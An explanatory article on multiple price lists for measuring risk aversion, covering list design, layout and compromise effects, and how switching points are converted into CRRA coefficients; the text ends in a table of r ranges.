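# Multiple Price Lists for Measuring Risk Aversion: Design, Random Payment and the CRRA Coefficient

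## What does a multiple price list measure?

A multiple price list is a table of two-option choices that economists use to measure a person's attitude to risk. One feature of the options, such as a sum of money or a probability, changes in steps from row to row, and the person picks an option in every row. The experimenter then draws one row at random and pays whatever the person chose there. Many researchers call it a "choice list". Drichoutis and Lusk (2016) note in *What Can Multiple Price Lists Really Tell Us about Risk Preferences?* that "multiple" is redundant, since any list implies repeated choices, but they keep it because the name is more common.

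Suppose Ruth chooses in every row between a sure amount and the same coin toss, which pays $40 on heads and $10 on tails.

| Row | Coin toss | Sure amount | Ruth's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 or $10 | $14 | Coin toss |
| 2 | $40 or $10 | $18 | Coin toss |
| 3 | $40 or $10 | $22 | Sure amount |
| 4 | $40 or $10 | $26 | Sure amount |
| 5 | $40 or $10 | $30 | Sure amount |

Ruth turns down $18 to keep the toss but gives up the toss for $22. Rows 2 and 3, where her choice changes, are her switching point. Her certainty equivalent, the amount she would find exactly as good as the toss, is between $18 and $22. If she had made only the choice in row 3, the experimenter would know only that her certainty equivalent is no higher than $22.

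Even five rows leave a gap of $4. In *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006) say that one of the method's main drawbacks is that the answers give only an interval, never a point. Their other concern is framing, since the layout of the table may influence the answers. They list as advantages that the format is relatively transparent to participants and gives them simple incentives to answer truthfully.

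### Certainty equivalent and risk premium

Economists call the coin toss a lottery, which is a set of possible payoffs, each with a probability. Its expected value is the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, here ½ × $40 + ½ × $10 = $25. Ruth would accept $22 instead, so she would give up at least $3 of expected value to avoid the risk. The risk premium is the expected value minus the certainty equivalent. If Ruth's certainty equivalent is $20, the middle of her interval, her risk premium is $5.

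A person with a positive premium is risk averse. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average payoff, so their premium is zero. Someone who chose the toss in row 4, turning down a sure $26 for a lottery worth $25 on average, would have a negative premium, which economists call risk seeking.

Expected utility theory traces the premium to the way a person values money. It assigns each payoff x a utility u(x), a number for how much the payoff is worth to the person, and it holds that people rank lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those utilities. For the coin toss the average is

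½u(40) + ½u(10),

and the certainty equivalent is the sure amount c for which u(c) equals it. Suppose that utility rises in a straight line. Then c is $25, the expected value. Suppose instead that the line bends and flattens as payoffs grow. Measured from $25, heads now adds $15 that counts for less than the $15 that tails takes away, and c falls below $25. In this theory the bend in the utility curve is all there is to risk aversion. Only the ranking of options matters, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, changes no choice.

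### The coefficient r

A premium of $5 belongs to one particular lottery, and it is hard to set beside a premium that another person showed for other prizes in another currency. Researchers therefore usually assume a formula for the utility curve with a single adjustable parameter, and report the parameter. The commonest choice is constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA:

u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r) if r is not 1, and u(x) = ln x if r = 1.

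*Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* (Wakker, 2008) describes the CRRA family as the one researchers most often use to fit utility functions to data, and as a source of many misunderstandings.

The slope of this curve at a payoff x is x^(−r), the value of one extra dollar to someone who already has x. The table compares this value at $40 and at $10 to show what each r means in practice. It also gives the certainty equivalent and risk premium that each r implies for Ruth's coin toss.

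| r | Worth of an extra dollar at $40, relative to $10 | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 times | $29.15 | −$4.15 |
| 0 | the same | $25.00 | $0 |
| 0.5 | one half | $22.50 | $2.50 |
| 1 | one quarter | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | one sixteenth | $16.00 | $9.00 |

Researchers reverse this calculation, using the interval that contains the certainty equivalent to find a range for r. The five-row list is too coarse to give a narrow range. A person with r = 0 and a person with r = 0.5 both choose the toss over a certain $22 but take a certain $26 over the toss, so they give identical answers although only the second is risk averse.

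The word "relative" refers to proportional changes in the payoff. Under CRRA, a 1 percent rise in the payoff x lowers the value of an extra dollar by about r percent. The coefficient is −x·u″(x)/u′(x), where u′ is the slope of the utility curve and u″ is the slope's rate of change. Leaving out x gives absolute risk aversion, which concerns changes in dollars. For the CRRA curve, it equals r/x and shrinks as payoffs grow. "Constant" means that the relative measure has the same value r at $10 and at $10,000.

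With CRRA utility, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number k does not change choices. The utility of kx is k^(1−r) times the utility of x, so the same factor appears on both sides of every comparison and cancels. (With logarithmic utility, where r = 1, ln k is added to both sides and also cancels.) If Ruth has r = 1, raising the prizes tenfold to $400 and $100 increases her certainty equivalent from $20 to $200 and her premium from $5 to $50, which is still a fifth of the expected value. If the experimenter multiplied the sure amounts by ten as well, she would switch between the same two rows.

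Adding a fixed sum to the prizes has a different effect. With $10 added to each, the toss pays $50 or $20, and Ruth values it at about $31.62. Her premium drops to $3.38, although r is still 1. Anyone who computes r must therefore decide what x includes. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002), the source of the best-known price list, uses only the experiment's own prizes as x. A researcher who added each person's savings to the prizes would get a different r from the same switch.

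Holt and Laury tested whether people have constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) by scaling up the payoffs. When they paid the larger sums in cash, people became more cautious. A switching point shows where a certainty equivalent lies whether or not CRRA is true, but calculating the coefficient also requires the CRRA formula.

The formula divides x^(1−r) by 1−r, which Holt and Laury note is necessary for utility to increase with money when r is above 1. With r = 2, for instance, x^(1−r) is 1/x, which falls from 0.1 to 0.025 as the payoff rises from $10 to $40. Dividing by 1−r, which is −1 here, gives −0.1 and −0.025, so the larger payoff has the larger utility.

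At r = 1, the utility function is the logarithm. The general formula is undefined there because its denominator is zero, but the slope x^(−r) is 1/x, which is the slope of ln x. Subtracting the constant 1/(1−r) from the general formula changes no choice and gives (x^(1−r) − 1)/(1−r), which approaches ln x as r approaches 1. For a payoff of $40 and r = 0.999, this expression is 3.696, compared with 3.689 for the logarithm.

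Coefficients from different papers are not always directly comparable, because some papers write the utility function as x^σ and report the exponent σ, which is 1−r. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) does this and calls σ the "relative risk aversion coefficient", although a higher σ means a greater willingness to take risks. In its example, someone who values a coin toss for $1 or nothing at 42 cents has a σ of about 0.8, and so an r of about 0.2. Holt and Laury classify an r of 0.2 as "slightly risk averse" and an r of 0.8 as "very risk averse", so confusing σ with r would badly misstate this person's risk aversion. Readers can tell which number a paper reports by checking its value for risk neutrality, which is 0 for r and 1 for σ.

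### What researchers want the number for

One use of measuring risk aversion is to compare people. In *Attitudes toward Risk*, Binswanger (1980) studied why richer and poorer farmers in India behaved differently. The poor might have disliked risk more, or they might have had the same attitudes but less access to credit and modern inputs. The answer mattered for policy because a government can change access to credit more easily than attitudes. Wealthier farmers in the experiment were slightly less risk averse, but the effect was not statistically significant. This result lends some support to the second explanation, though Binswanger warned that there may be theoretical objections to applying such findings to real farm decisions.

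Echenique and Prasad remark that experimenters very often measure risk attitude when they are studying something else, to see how their main findings relate to risk. For example, participants in laboratory auctions tend to bid more than game theory predicts. Holt and Laury report that some economists attribute this to risk aversion and others to careless decisions, since overbidding costs little. By measuring each bidder's r separately, experimenters can check whether the more risk-averse bidders are the ones who overbid.

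A model of saving, insurance or bidding that contains a CRRA utility function needs a value for r to produce numerical results. Auction theorists commonly assume this function because it is convenient to compute with. Holt and Laury had auction research in mind when they set the prizes in their own list. They chose the prizes so that one of the possible switching points would correspond to an r between 0.41 and 0.68, a range around the value of 0.5 that statistical studies of auction data had reported.

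### Where the method came from

Economists disagree about who made the first list. *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* (Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, 2018) traces lists with varying probabilities to a 1957 book by Davidson, Suppes and Siegel, who did not pay people according to their answers. Another common candidate is a 1969 article by Miller, Meyer and Lanzetta in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, on choices among gambles with equal expected values. Echenique and Prasad credit a 1981 article by Binswanger. The date depends partly on what counts as a price list, as Binswanger's 1980 design shows.

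Binswanger worked with 240 households in six villages of semi-arid India, where schooling in the sample averaged 2.6 years. An earlier survey there had used interviews about imaginary gambles to find certainty equivalents, but two of the interviewers tended to get substantially different figures from the same respondents. Binswanger instead used coin tosses for real money. Farmers chose from a menu that ranged from a sure 50 rupees to a toss for 200 rupees or nothing, with options in between such as a toss for 150 rupees or 30. Among the main options, each step towards the riskier end raised the average payoff and widened the spread, except the last, which widened the spread but left the average at 100 rupees. Only a risk-neutral or risk-seeking person had a reason to take that last step.

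The farmers had days to think over the choice and consult relatives and friends. Photographs showed the winnings as coins for those who could not read. The stakes started at a hundredth of these amounts and rose in stages, and the largest prizes that Binswanger paid exceeded a month's income for an unskilled labourer. Each farmer picked one lottery from the whole menu instead of making a choice in each row, so the menu was similar to a price list but did not meet the definition used here.

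Economists could already find a certainty equivalent by asking people to state it. In 1964 Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed a payment scheme meant to reward people for stating their true valuation of a lottery. But Freeman and colleagues recount that in later experiments, people put a higher value on one lottery and then chose the other when offered both. Stated valuations also depended on the wording of the question. Holt and Laury cite an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which people asked a high price to sell a lottery and offered a low price to buy one, so the same people could look risk seeking as sellers and risk averse as buyers.

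A price list replaces the stated figure with a series of simple choices. *Experimental comparison of individual behavior under risk and under uncertainty* (Cohen, Jaffray and Said, 1987) contains an early example of the kind of list in Ruth's table, which keeps the lottery fixed and uses the choices to find its certainty equivalent.

Each row of Holt and Laury's 2002 list offers a choice between two lotteries. The safer one pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10, and these prizes are the same in all ten rows. The probability of the higher prize is the same for both lotteries and rises from 1/10 in the first row to 1 in the last, where the choice is between a certain $2.00 and a certain $3.85. A risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery in the first four rows and then switches to the riskier one, while a more risk-averse person switches later. Holt and Laury used choices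 to avoid the problems with buying and selling prices.

Holt and Laury's article made the method standard. It had more than 3,700 Google Scholar citations by 2016, and Freeman and colleagues now call choice lists the "workhorse method" for measuring individual preferences in experimental economics. The term "multiple price list" has come to cover both designs. Echenique and Prasad, for example, describe a list of sure amounts against a fixed lottery and credit Holt and Laury with popularising it. In Holt and Laury's own table, however, a switch gives a range for r only once the researcher has assumed a utility function, and it does not bracket the certainty equivalent of any one lottery.

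## How is a list built, and does its layout change the answers?

The designer of a sure-payoff list chooses the lottery, the lowest and highest sure amounts, the size of the steps between them and the order of the rows. The designer also decides whether to include rows in which one option is plainly better, as a check on understanding, and whether to let people switch more than once. Economists who rearranged the tables found that some people's answers changed with the layout. If everyone knew their certainty equivalent and just had to look it up in the table, these decisions would affect only the precision of the measurement.

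### The lottery and the sure amounts

Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009), in *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?*, took a sure-payoff list into the homes of a representative sample of German adults. The lottery paid €300 or nothing at even odds, and 452 people worked through these twenty rows:

| Row | Lottery | Sure amount | Better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300 or €0 | €0 | Lottery |
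| 2 to 15 | €300 or €0 | €10 to €140, in steps of €10 | Lottery |
| 16 | €300 or €0 | €150 | Equal |
| 17 to 20 | €300 or €0 | €160 to €190, in steps of €10 | Sure amount |

In *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Holzmeister and Stefan (2020) gave 198 students in Innsbruck a shorter list. Its lottery paid €15 or €5, also at even odds.

| Row | Lottery | Sure amount | Lottery's average minus sure amount |
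|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €15 or €5 | €5.00 | €5.00 |
| 2 | €15 or €5 | €6.25 | €3.75 |
| 3 | €15 or €5 | €7.50 | €2.50 |
| 4 | €15 or €5 | €8.75 | €1.25 |
| 5 | €15 or €5 | €10.00 | €0.00 |
| 6 | €15 or €5 | €11.25 | −€1.25 |
| 7 | €15 or €5 | €12.50 | −€2.50 |
| 8 | €15 or €5 | €13.75 | −€3.75 |
| 9 | €15 or €5 | €15.00 | −€5.00 |

The German lottery pays €150 on average, so a risk-neutral person takes it in rows 1 to 15, is indifferent in row 16 and takes the sure amount from row 17 on. The Innsbruck lottery pays €10 on average, and a risk-neutral person switches at row 5. Risk-averse people switch in an earlier row of either table because they will give up the lottery for a smaller sure amount.

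Prizes of €300 are expensive. Dohmen and colleagues gave each participant only a one-in-seven chance of being paid, which lowers the expected payment to a risk-neutral participant from €155 to about €22.

Both lotteries have even odds, which are easy to picture as a coin toss. They differ in their worst outcome, which matters a good deal for the coefficient r. Under CRRA utility with r at 1 or above, a payoff of zero has a utility of minus infinity, so a person with such an r would take any positive sum over the German lottery. Everyone whose r is above about 0.80 would accept the €10 in row 2, because the lottery is worth less than that to them, so people with an r of 0.9 and an r of 5 give the same answers. The Innsbruck lottery pays at least €5, and only people with an r above about 3.9 would accept the €6.25 in its second row.

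That wider reach comes with poor resolution among ordinary degrees of risk aversion. Someone with an r of 0.1 values the Innsbruck lottery at about €9.87, and someone with an r of 0.9 values it at about €8.79. Both amounts lie between €8.75 and €10, so these two people give identical answers in all nine rows. On the German list they would switch thirteen rows apart. A step of €1.25 is large for a lottery whose prizes are only €10 apart and whose worst outcome is still a gain.

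The sure amounts need to cover the certainty equivalents that people are likely to have. The Innsbruck amounts run from the lottery's worst prize to its best, so no sensible valuation falls outside them. Covering the full range of the German lottery in steps of €10 would take 31 rows. Dohmen and colleagues used twenty rows and stopped at €190, so they learn only that the certainty equivalent is above €190 when someone chooses the lottery in every row. They lost little information by stopping there, since 77.8 percent of participants were risk averse and only 9.1 percent were risk seeking.

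Small steps help only if people distinguish between amounts that close together. On the German list, answers bunched at prominent amounts such as €50, €100 and €150. The most common certainty equivalent was €100 and the median was €80. Some people who gave €100 probably chose a round number without carefully comparing it with €90, so a €10 interval makes their answers look more precise than they are. Dohmen and colleagues repeated their analysis with wider intervals, which smooth out most of the bunching.

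A row whose sure amount equals the lottery's expected value also makes answers ambiguous. In row 5 of the Innsbruck list, a risk-neutral student can choose either option, so the researcher cannot distinguish this student from one who is slightly risk averse or slightly risk seeking. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre used the same lottery in *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, but their ten sure amounts jump from €9.45 in row 5 to €10.55 in row 6, so a risk-neutral person has only one place to switch.

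### Check rows and the single switch

In the first German row, the alternative to the lottery is €0. The lottery cannot pay less and may pay €300, so anyone who chooses the €0 has misunderstood the task or is not paying attention. The Innsbruck list has a similar check at each end, since nobody should take €5 over a lottery that pays at least €5, or turn down €15 for a lottery that pays at most €15. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre's list has the same two rows, and in the full ten-row version none of their students took the sure €5 and all of them took the sure €15. Such rows are more useful with participants who have less practice in reading tables.

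Check rows, where one option is clearly better, are less useful when the designer allows only one switch. Participants who answer each row separately can contradict themselves, which may reveal confusion or inattention. If the software accepts a single switching point and fills in the other rows, the only visible errors are switching at an absurd point and never switching.

Designers enforce the single switch in different ways. Dohmen and colleagues had the interviewer go down the rows one at a time. When a participant first preferred the sure amount, the interviewer asked whether they would also prefer all the higher amounts. If they agreed, as every participant did, the interviewer filled in the remaining rows. People who prefer more money to less should agree, though some participants may also have found it easier to say yes to an interviewer than to continue with the table. Holzmeister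 and Stefan enforced the switch on the computer. They were testing whether a person's answers were consistent across four methods of measuring risk aversion, and contradictions within one list would have complicated the comparison.

Holt and Laury let people switch back and forth between the options, and 28 of their 212 participants did so in the first set of real choices. Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2004), in *Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences Using Field Experiments*, suggest that people who switch several times may be indifferent between the options over a range of rows. Their software asked for a single switching point but let participants mark rows where they were indifferent. This keeps the answers orderly without forcing people to express a preference they do not have. The researcher then has a wider interval for that person's risk aversion, which probably reflects how definite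 their preference is.

### Holt and Laury's ten rows

Holt and Laury's list keeps the prizes fixed and varies their probabilities. The safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10.

| Row | Probability of $2.00 or $3.85 | Probability of $1.60 or $0.10 | Safer lottery's average minus riskier lottery's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 9/10 | $1.17 |
| 2 | 2/10 | 8/10 | $0.83 |
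| 3 | 3/10 | 7/10 | $0.50 |
| 4 | 4/10 | 6/10 | $0.16 |
| 5 | 5/10 | 5/10 | −$0.18 |
| 6 | 6/10 | 4/10 | −$0.51 |
| 7 | 7/10 | 3/10 | −$0.85 |
| 8 | 8/10 | 2/10 | −$1.18 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 | −$1.52 |
| 10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | −$1.85 |

Each row moves 10 percentage points of probability from the lower prize to the higher one. This raises the safer lottery's average payoff by 4 cents, because its prizes are 40 cents apart, and the riskier lottery's by 37.5 cents. The averages are equal when the probability of the higher prize is about 0.45, which falls between rows 4 and 5, so a risk-neutral person chooses the safer lottery four times and then switches to the riskier one.

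Participants did not see the last column. Holt and Laury explained the probabilities with a ten-sided die and left people to judge the lotteries for themselves. Judging them is harder than choosing from a sure-payoff list, where one option never changes and the other is a sum of money that grows from row to row.

Harrison and colleagues regard row 10, where both payoffs are certain, only as a test of whether participants understood the instructions. Row 1 is not such a test, because choosing the riskier lottery there is consistent with CRRA utility if r is below −1.71. That choice gives up $1.17 on average for a one-in-ten chance of $3.85.

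The rows always cover probabilities up to 1, so the designer controls the list mainly through the four prizes. Holt and Laury chose theirs so that four safe choices would correspond to an r between −0.15 and 0.15, centred on risk neutrality. Equal steps in probability do not give equal steps in r. Harrison and colleagues report that the interval for r is 0.26 wide for someone who makes five safe choices and 0.76 wide for someone who makes only one. To add precision, they gave each participant four lists with different prizes, which together divide the scale of r at 36 points between −1.84 and 2.21. They also offered a finer list inside the interval where a person had switched. In the standard layout, this reduced the median width of the interval from 0.32 to 0.03, but it complicates the incentive to answer truthfully because later rows depend on earlier answers.

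### The pull towards the middle

Suppose a person with no clear preference switches halfway down the page. On the German list, they switch between €90 and €100, which corresponds to an r of about 0.4. On the Innsbruck list, the middle row is the lottery's expected value, so they look roughly risk neutral. On Holt and Laury's list, they make five safe choices, which puts r between 0.15 and 0.41. Dohmen and colleagues calculate a mean and median r between 0.43 and 0.48 for the German participants. The answers were widely spread, so most participants were clearly not picking the middle, but the average is close to what switching in the middle would produce, which is a reason to test for a layout effect.

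Harrison and colleagues tested whether people favor the middle of a list with 253 Danish adults, recruited from the civil register, in hotel rooms around the country. Participants completed paired-lottery lists with prizes of up to 4,500 kroner, about $687, and each had a one-in-ten chance of payment. Some sessions used the standard ten rows, while others used six rows chosen to put the middle of the list at a lower or a higher probability. If the middle attracts people, they should look less risk averse in the low version and more risk averse in the high version.

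| Version | Probability of the higher prizes, by row | r of a person who switches in the middle | Mean r in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Low | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1 | −0.49 to 0.15 | 0.43 |
| High | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 0.91 |

The third column applies to only one of the four sets of prizes, a scaled-up copy of Holt and Laury's, while the means cover all four, but comparing them gives a rough idea of how strong the pull toward the middle is. If everyone had switched in the middle, the low and high versions would have produced values of r about 1 apart. The means differ by 0.48, so factors other than position mostly determined the answers. Still, a shift of 0.24 in either direction is large by the standards of this research, and is almost a full row of Holt and Laury's list. In the same data,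 students had an r only 0.33 higher than non-students, so a researcher who compared two groups using differently spaced lists could easily mistake the effect of the spacing for a difference between the groups.

The evidence is stronger for the high version than for the low version. Harrison and colleagues varied the layout between sessions, so different people saw different versions. When they controlled for age, education and other characteristics, the high version still raised r by 0.27, but the effect of the low version was no longer statistically significant.

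They do not take such effects as proof that people are irrational. Someone unsure what a lottery is worth to them may reasonably look for clues, and the ends of the table could suggest what the experimenter considers a normal answer. This clue is weak in a paired-lottery list, because probabilities have to lie between 0 and 1 anyway, but in a sure-payoff list the experimenter picks the limits. A participant who notices that the German list stops at €190, for a lottery with a €300 prize, might well conclude that few people value the lottery more highly.

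Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, link the pull toward the middle of a list to the compromise effect, in which an option appeals more because it is near the middle of the available choices. They manipulated the effect in price lists that 550 participants completed. They worry that a researcher who ignores it will attribute choices to a person's utility curve when those choices were partly a response to the other rows on the page.

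### Removing rows

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre removed rows from the list and left the others unchanged. Their 145 students at a university in Barcelona completed Holt and Laury's list, with the prizes tripled and converted to euros, once or twice in full and several times with three of the ten rows missing. Rows 4 to 7 appeared in every version. Another test did the same with their sure-payoff list and 104 students. The table gives the percentage who chose the safer option, which is the sure amount in the sure-payoff list, in the rows common to every version.

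| List and row | All ten rows | Rows 1 to 3 removed | Rows 8 to 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt–Laury, row 4 | 97 | 99 | 97 |
| Holt–Laury, row 5 | 89 | 91 | 80 |
| Holt–Laury, row 6 | 71 | 76 | 58 |
| Holt–Laury, row 7 | 34 | 36 | 18 |
| Sure-payoff, row 4 (€8.30) | 29 | 24 | 37 |
| Sure-payoff, row 5 (€9.45) | 73 | 66 | 72 |
| Sure-payoff, row 6 (€10.55) | 93 | 91 | 96 |
| Sure-payoff, row 7 (€11.70) | 100 | 98 | 97 |

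When Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre removed the last three rows of the Holt–Laury list, safe choices in row 7 fell by almost half, even though row 7 itself was unchanged. They compared each student's answers in the two versions and found significant differences in row 6 (p = 0.007) and row 7 (p = 0.001). Removing the first three rows had no significant effect.

In the four rows that both lists share, students made an average of 2.91 safe choices with the full list and 2.53 with the list that omitted its last three rows. The difference of 0.38 rows is very roughly 0.1 in r. This is smaller than the Danish effect, but the two are not strictly comparable because Harrison and colleagues also changed the spacing of the rows.

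The rows that were removed came at the end of the page and also had the best chances of the higher prizes. To separate the effect of position from that of the odds, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre repeated the Holt–Laury experiment with the table upside down, so that the best rows came at the top. Removing those rows still made people less cautious, with safe choices falling from 67 to 49 percent in row 6 and from 31 to 16 percent in row 7. When no rows were removed, the percentages were almost the same in either direction.

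They also conclude that the middle did not attract their students. The share of safe choices in the fourth row, the middle of a seven-row list, ranged from 36 to 97 percent depending on which rows were missing. This rules out many students always switching at the middle, but not a weaker pull towards it like the Danish one. Removing the last three rows moves the middle of the list upwards, where a switch implies less risk aversion, and the students became less risk averse. Removing the first three moves it downwards, and safe choices rose slightly. Turning the table upside down leaves the middle where it was, so that test does not rule out a weaker pull either. A simple pull towards the middle does not explain why removing the last three rows had a much larger effect than removing the first three.

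In the sure-payoff list, none of the changes was statistically significant. The test had less power, with 83 answers in each version compared with 144 and 122 for the Holt–Laury list, but it would probably have detected a drop as large as the one in row 7. Several of the small changes were again toward the new middle. For example, slightly fewer people accepted €8.30 or €9.45 when the lowest amounts were removed. The sure-payoff list therefore seems more resistant to the removal of rows, but it may not be immune.

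Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre say they do not know why the two formats differ. The sure-payoff format may be easier because a student can roughly value a coin toss between €15 and €5 and compare each row with that value. In the Holt–Laury list both options change in every row, so a student cannot reuse a single value and, if the comparison is difficult, has more reason to look at the rest of the table. Anderson, Harrison and colleagues found in *Valuation using multiple price list formats* that the amounts people would pay for products were robust to changes in framing. This would fit the same explanation, because people usually have some idea of what a product costs. Neither experiment tested the explanation directly. Every version here was a list, so these results do not show whether answers in a list differ from answers to a single isolated choice.

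### Remedies

One remedy is to give participants lists with different ranges or spacings, so that the middle of one list doesn't influence everyone's answers. In the Danish experiment, the mean r was 0.43 in the low version and 0.91 in the high version, which average to 0.67, the mean in the standard version. A match this close is partly luck, and it shows only that the skewed versions balance around the standard one. If the standard layout also biases answers, averaging does not remove that bias. Averaging also doesn't help with an individual who has seen only one version. If a researcher wants to rank people by risk aversion, giving everyone the same versions prevents differences in layout from affecting the ranking.

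Harrison and colleagues advise against shuffling the rows to avoid a fixed middle, though some psychologists shuffle them when measuring patience. If people are attracted to the centre of the page whatever appears there, shuffling turns a systematic error into a random one and makes the answers noisier. It also makes the task harder, since a participant can no longer go down an ordered column and stop where the sure amount becomes good enough. Shuffling is also difficult to combine with enforced switching, because a consistent person may have to switch between the options many times.

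Designers can keep the rows in order but vary which row they ask about first. Holden, Tione and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation Bias in Multiple Price Lists*, tested this with 906 farmers in rural Malawi, each of whom completed twenty lists. Starting at the top or bottom and going row by row biased the switching points by up to 0.4 standard deviations. Starting at a random row reduced the bias to 0.08 standard deviations or less and made the interviews shorter and less tiring for the farmers. The starting point mattered much more than the direction of the table had in Barcelona. The Barcelona students could see the whole table, while a farmer who hears one row at a time has to answer before knowing what the later rows will offer. Dohmen and colleagues' interviewers also started every participant at the €0 row. Their participants could refer to the full table, which may have reduced any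 such bias, but researchers can't measure it when everyone starts at the same row.

Random starting points have so far been the most effective remedy for interviews conducted row by row. The range of sure amounts may also influence people's answers, and random starting points do not solve this because every farmer with the same list still faces the same highest and lowest rows.

The remaining approach is to let the layout influence the answers and subtract its effect afterwards. To do this, the designer has to vary the layout deliberately. If everyone sees one version, a switch near the middle could reflect either a person's preferences or a tendency to switch near the middle of any list, and no calculation can separate the two. If the same choice appears near the middle of one list and near the end of another, the difference in how often people choose the sure amount gives an estimate of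 the layout's effect. The simplest correction, which Harrison and colleagues used, is to add a term to the statistical analysis for each version of the list.

In *Controlling for the Compromise Effect Debiases Estimates of Risk Preference Parameters*, Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) estimate a person's underlying preferences and the compromise effect in one model of choice. In *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, Jack, McDermott and Sautmann randomly vary the order of the list and use a model that also allows for errors. In their data from South Africa, the order effects were large enough that ignoring them would have distorted conclusions about what people were willing to pay.

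These corrections work well for comparing groups or estimating an average r, but they are less reliable for estimating one person's r. A single list gives only one switching point per person, so the researcher has to use other people's answers to estimate how far the layout moved it. The layout may have no effect on someone with firm preferences, but it may shift the switching point of someone with vague preferences most of the way to the middle. Subtracting the same amount from both would make the first person's r less accurate. To estimate the shift separately for each person, the researcher needs to give every participant several lists with different middles, which makes the experiment longer and participants more likely to become tired or careless.

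## How does a switching point become a coefficient of relative risk aversion?

A switch on a sure-payoff list puts a person's certainty equivalent between two amounts of money. For each amount, a researcher finds the r that would make a person with CRRA utility indifferent between that amount and the lottery. These two values bound the person's r. Ruth, who turned down $18 but accepted $22 instead of a coin toss for $40 or $10, has an r between about 0.60 and 1.45.

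*Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025) calls this mapping from switching points to coefficients intuitive. But the researcher has to make choices at several steps, and some of these choices change r a great deal.

### The indifference equation

Take a lottery that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise, where y is above zero. Under expected utility, a sure amount c is exactly as good as the lottery if

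u(c) = p·u(x) + (1−p)·u(y).

In the CRRA formula, each utility is a payoff to the power 1−r, divided by 1−r. Multiplying both sides by 1−r removes the division and leaves

c^(1−r) = p·x^(1−r) + (1−p)·y^(1−r).

Raising both sides to the power 1/(1−r) then gives the certainty equivalent:

c = [p·x^(1−r) + (1−p)·y^(1−r)]^(1/(1−r)).

When r is 1, utility is the logarithm, so ln c = p·ln x + (1−p)·ln y, and c is x^p · y^(1−p).

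The lottery in Holzmeister and Stefan's Innsbruck list pays €15 or €5 at even odds. With r = 0, its certainty equivalent c is the expected value, €10. With r = 0.5, the power 1 − r is one half, so √c is the average of √15 and √5, about 3.055, and c is €9.33. With r = 1, c is √(15 × 5), or €8.66. With r = 2, the power is −1, so 1/c is the average of 1/15 and 1/5, which is 2/15, and c is €7.50.

These calculations find c from r, but researchers get c from a price list and need to find r. No general formula gives r, because it appears in three exponents, so they solve for it numerically. This works because each c strictly between y and x corresponds to exactly one r.

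To see why, write the indifference condition as a balance between what the lottery might add to c and what it might take away:

p·[u(x) − u(c)] = (1−p)·[u(c) − u(y)].

If we measure both sides in units of what one extra euro is worth at c, an extra euro at another payoff z is worth (c/z)^r. As r rises, this value falls for payoffs above c and grows for payoffs below c, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. If one person is indifferent at c, someone with a higher r therefore prefers to take c and has a lower certainty equivalent. The certainty equivalent approaches the worse prize as r rises without limit and the better prize as r falls without limit, so it equals each amount in between at exactly one value of r.

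The usual search method is bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains the answer. Suppose c is €8.75. This is between €10, the value at r = 0, and €8.66, the value at r = 1, so r is between 0 and 1. The midpoint, r = 0.5, gives €9.33, which is too high, so r must be above 0.5. The next two trials, 0.75 and 0.875, give €8.99 and €8.82, which are also too high. Then 0.9375 gives €8.74, which is slightly too low, so r is between 0.875 and 0.9375. After ten halvings the range is about 0.001 wide, and r is about 0.93.

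A program that uses the second equation above to search for r can wrongly return r = 1, because at that value every exponent is zero and both sides equal 1, whatever c is. The third equation, with the logarithmic formula at r = 1, avoids this problem.

Searching only below r = 1 causes a different error, which Wakker illustrates with lotteries over years of life. An imaginary patient faces 50 or 10 more years, with probabilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the longer life, and has certainty equivalents of 29, 19 and 13.5 years. CRRA utility with r = 1.52 fits these almost perfectly, predicting 29.0, 19.0 and 13.4 years. A researcher who fits only power functions with a positive exponent, which restricts r to values below 1, gets an estimate that approaches 1 and predictions of 33.4, 22.4 and 15.0 years. The researcher might wrongly conclude that CRRA utility does not suit this patient. Wakker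 reports seeing several real attempts fail for this reason, none of them published. As a quick check, r is above 1 if the observed certainty equivalent c is lower than x^p · y^(1−p), the certainty equivalent at r = 1 for a lottery that gives x with probability p and y otherwise.

### Equal steps in money, unequal steps in r

Solving the equation for each sure amount in the Innsbruck list gives the range of r for every possible switch.

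| First sure amount accepted | Certainty equivalent | Range of r | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| €6.25 | €5.00 to €6.25 | above 3.93 | no upper limit |
| €7.50 | €6.25 to €7.50 | 2.00 to 3.93 | 1.93 |
| €8.75 | €7.50 to €8.75 | 0.93 to 2.00 | 1.07 |
| €10.00 | €8.75 to €10.00 | 0 to 0.93 | 0.93 |
| €11.25 | €10.00 to €11.25 | −1.07 to 0 | 1.07 |
| €12.50 | €11.25 to €12.50 | −2.71 to −1.07 | 1.64 |
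| €13.75 | €12.50 to €13.75 | −6.96 to −2.71 | 4.25 |
| €15.00 | €13.75 to €15.00 | below −6.96 | no lower limit |

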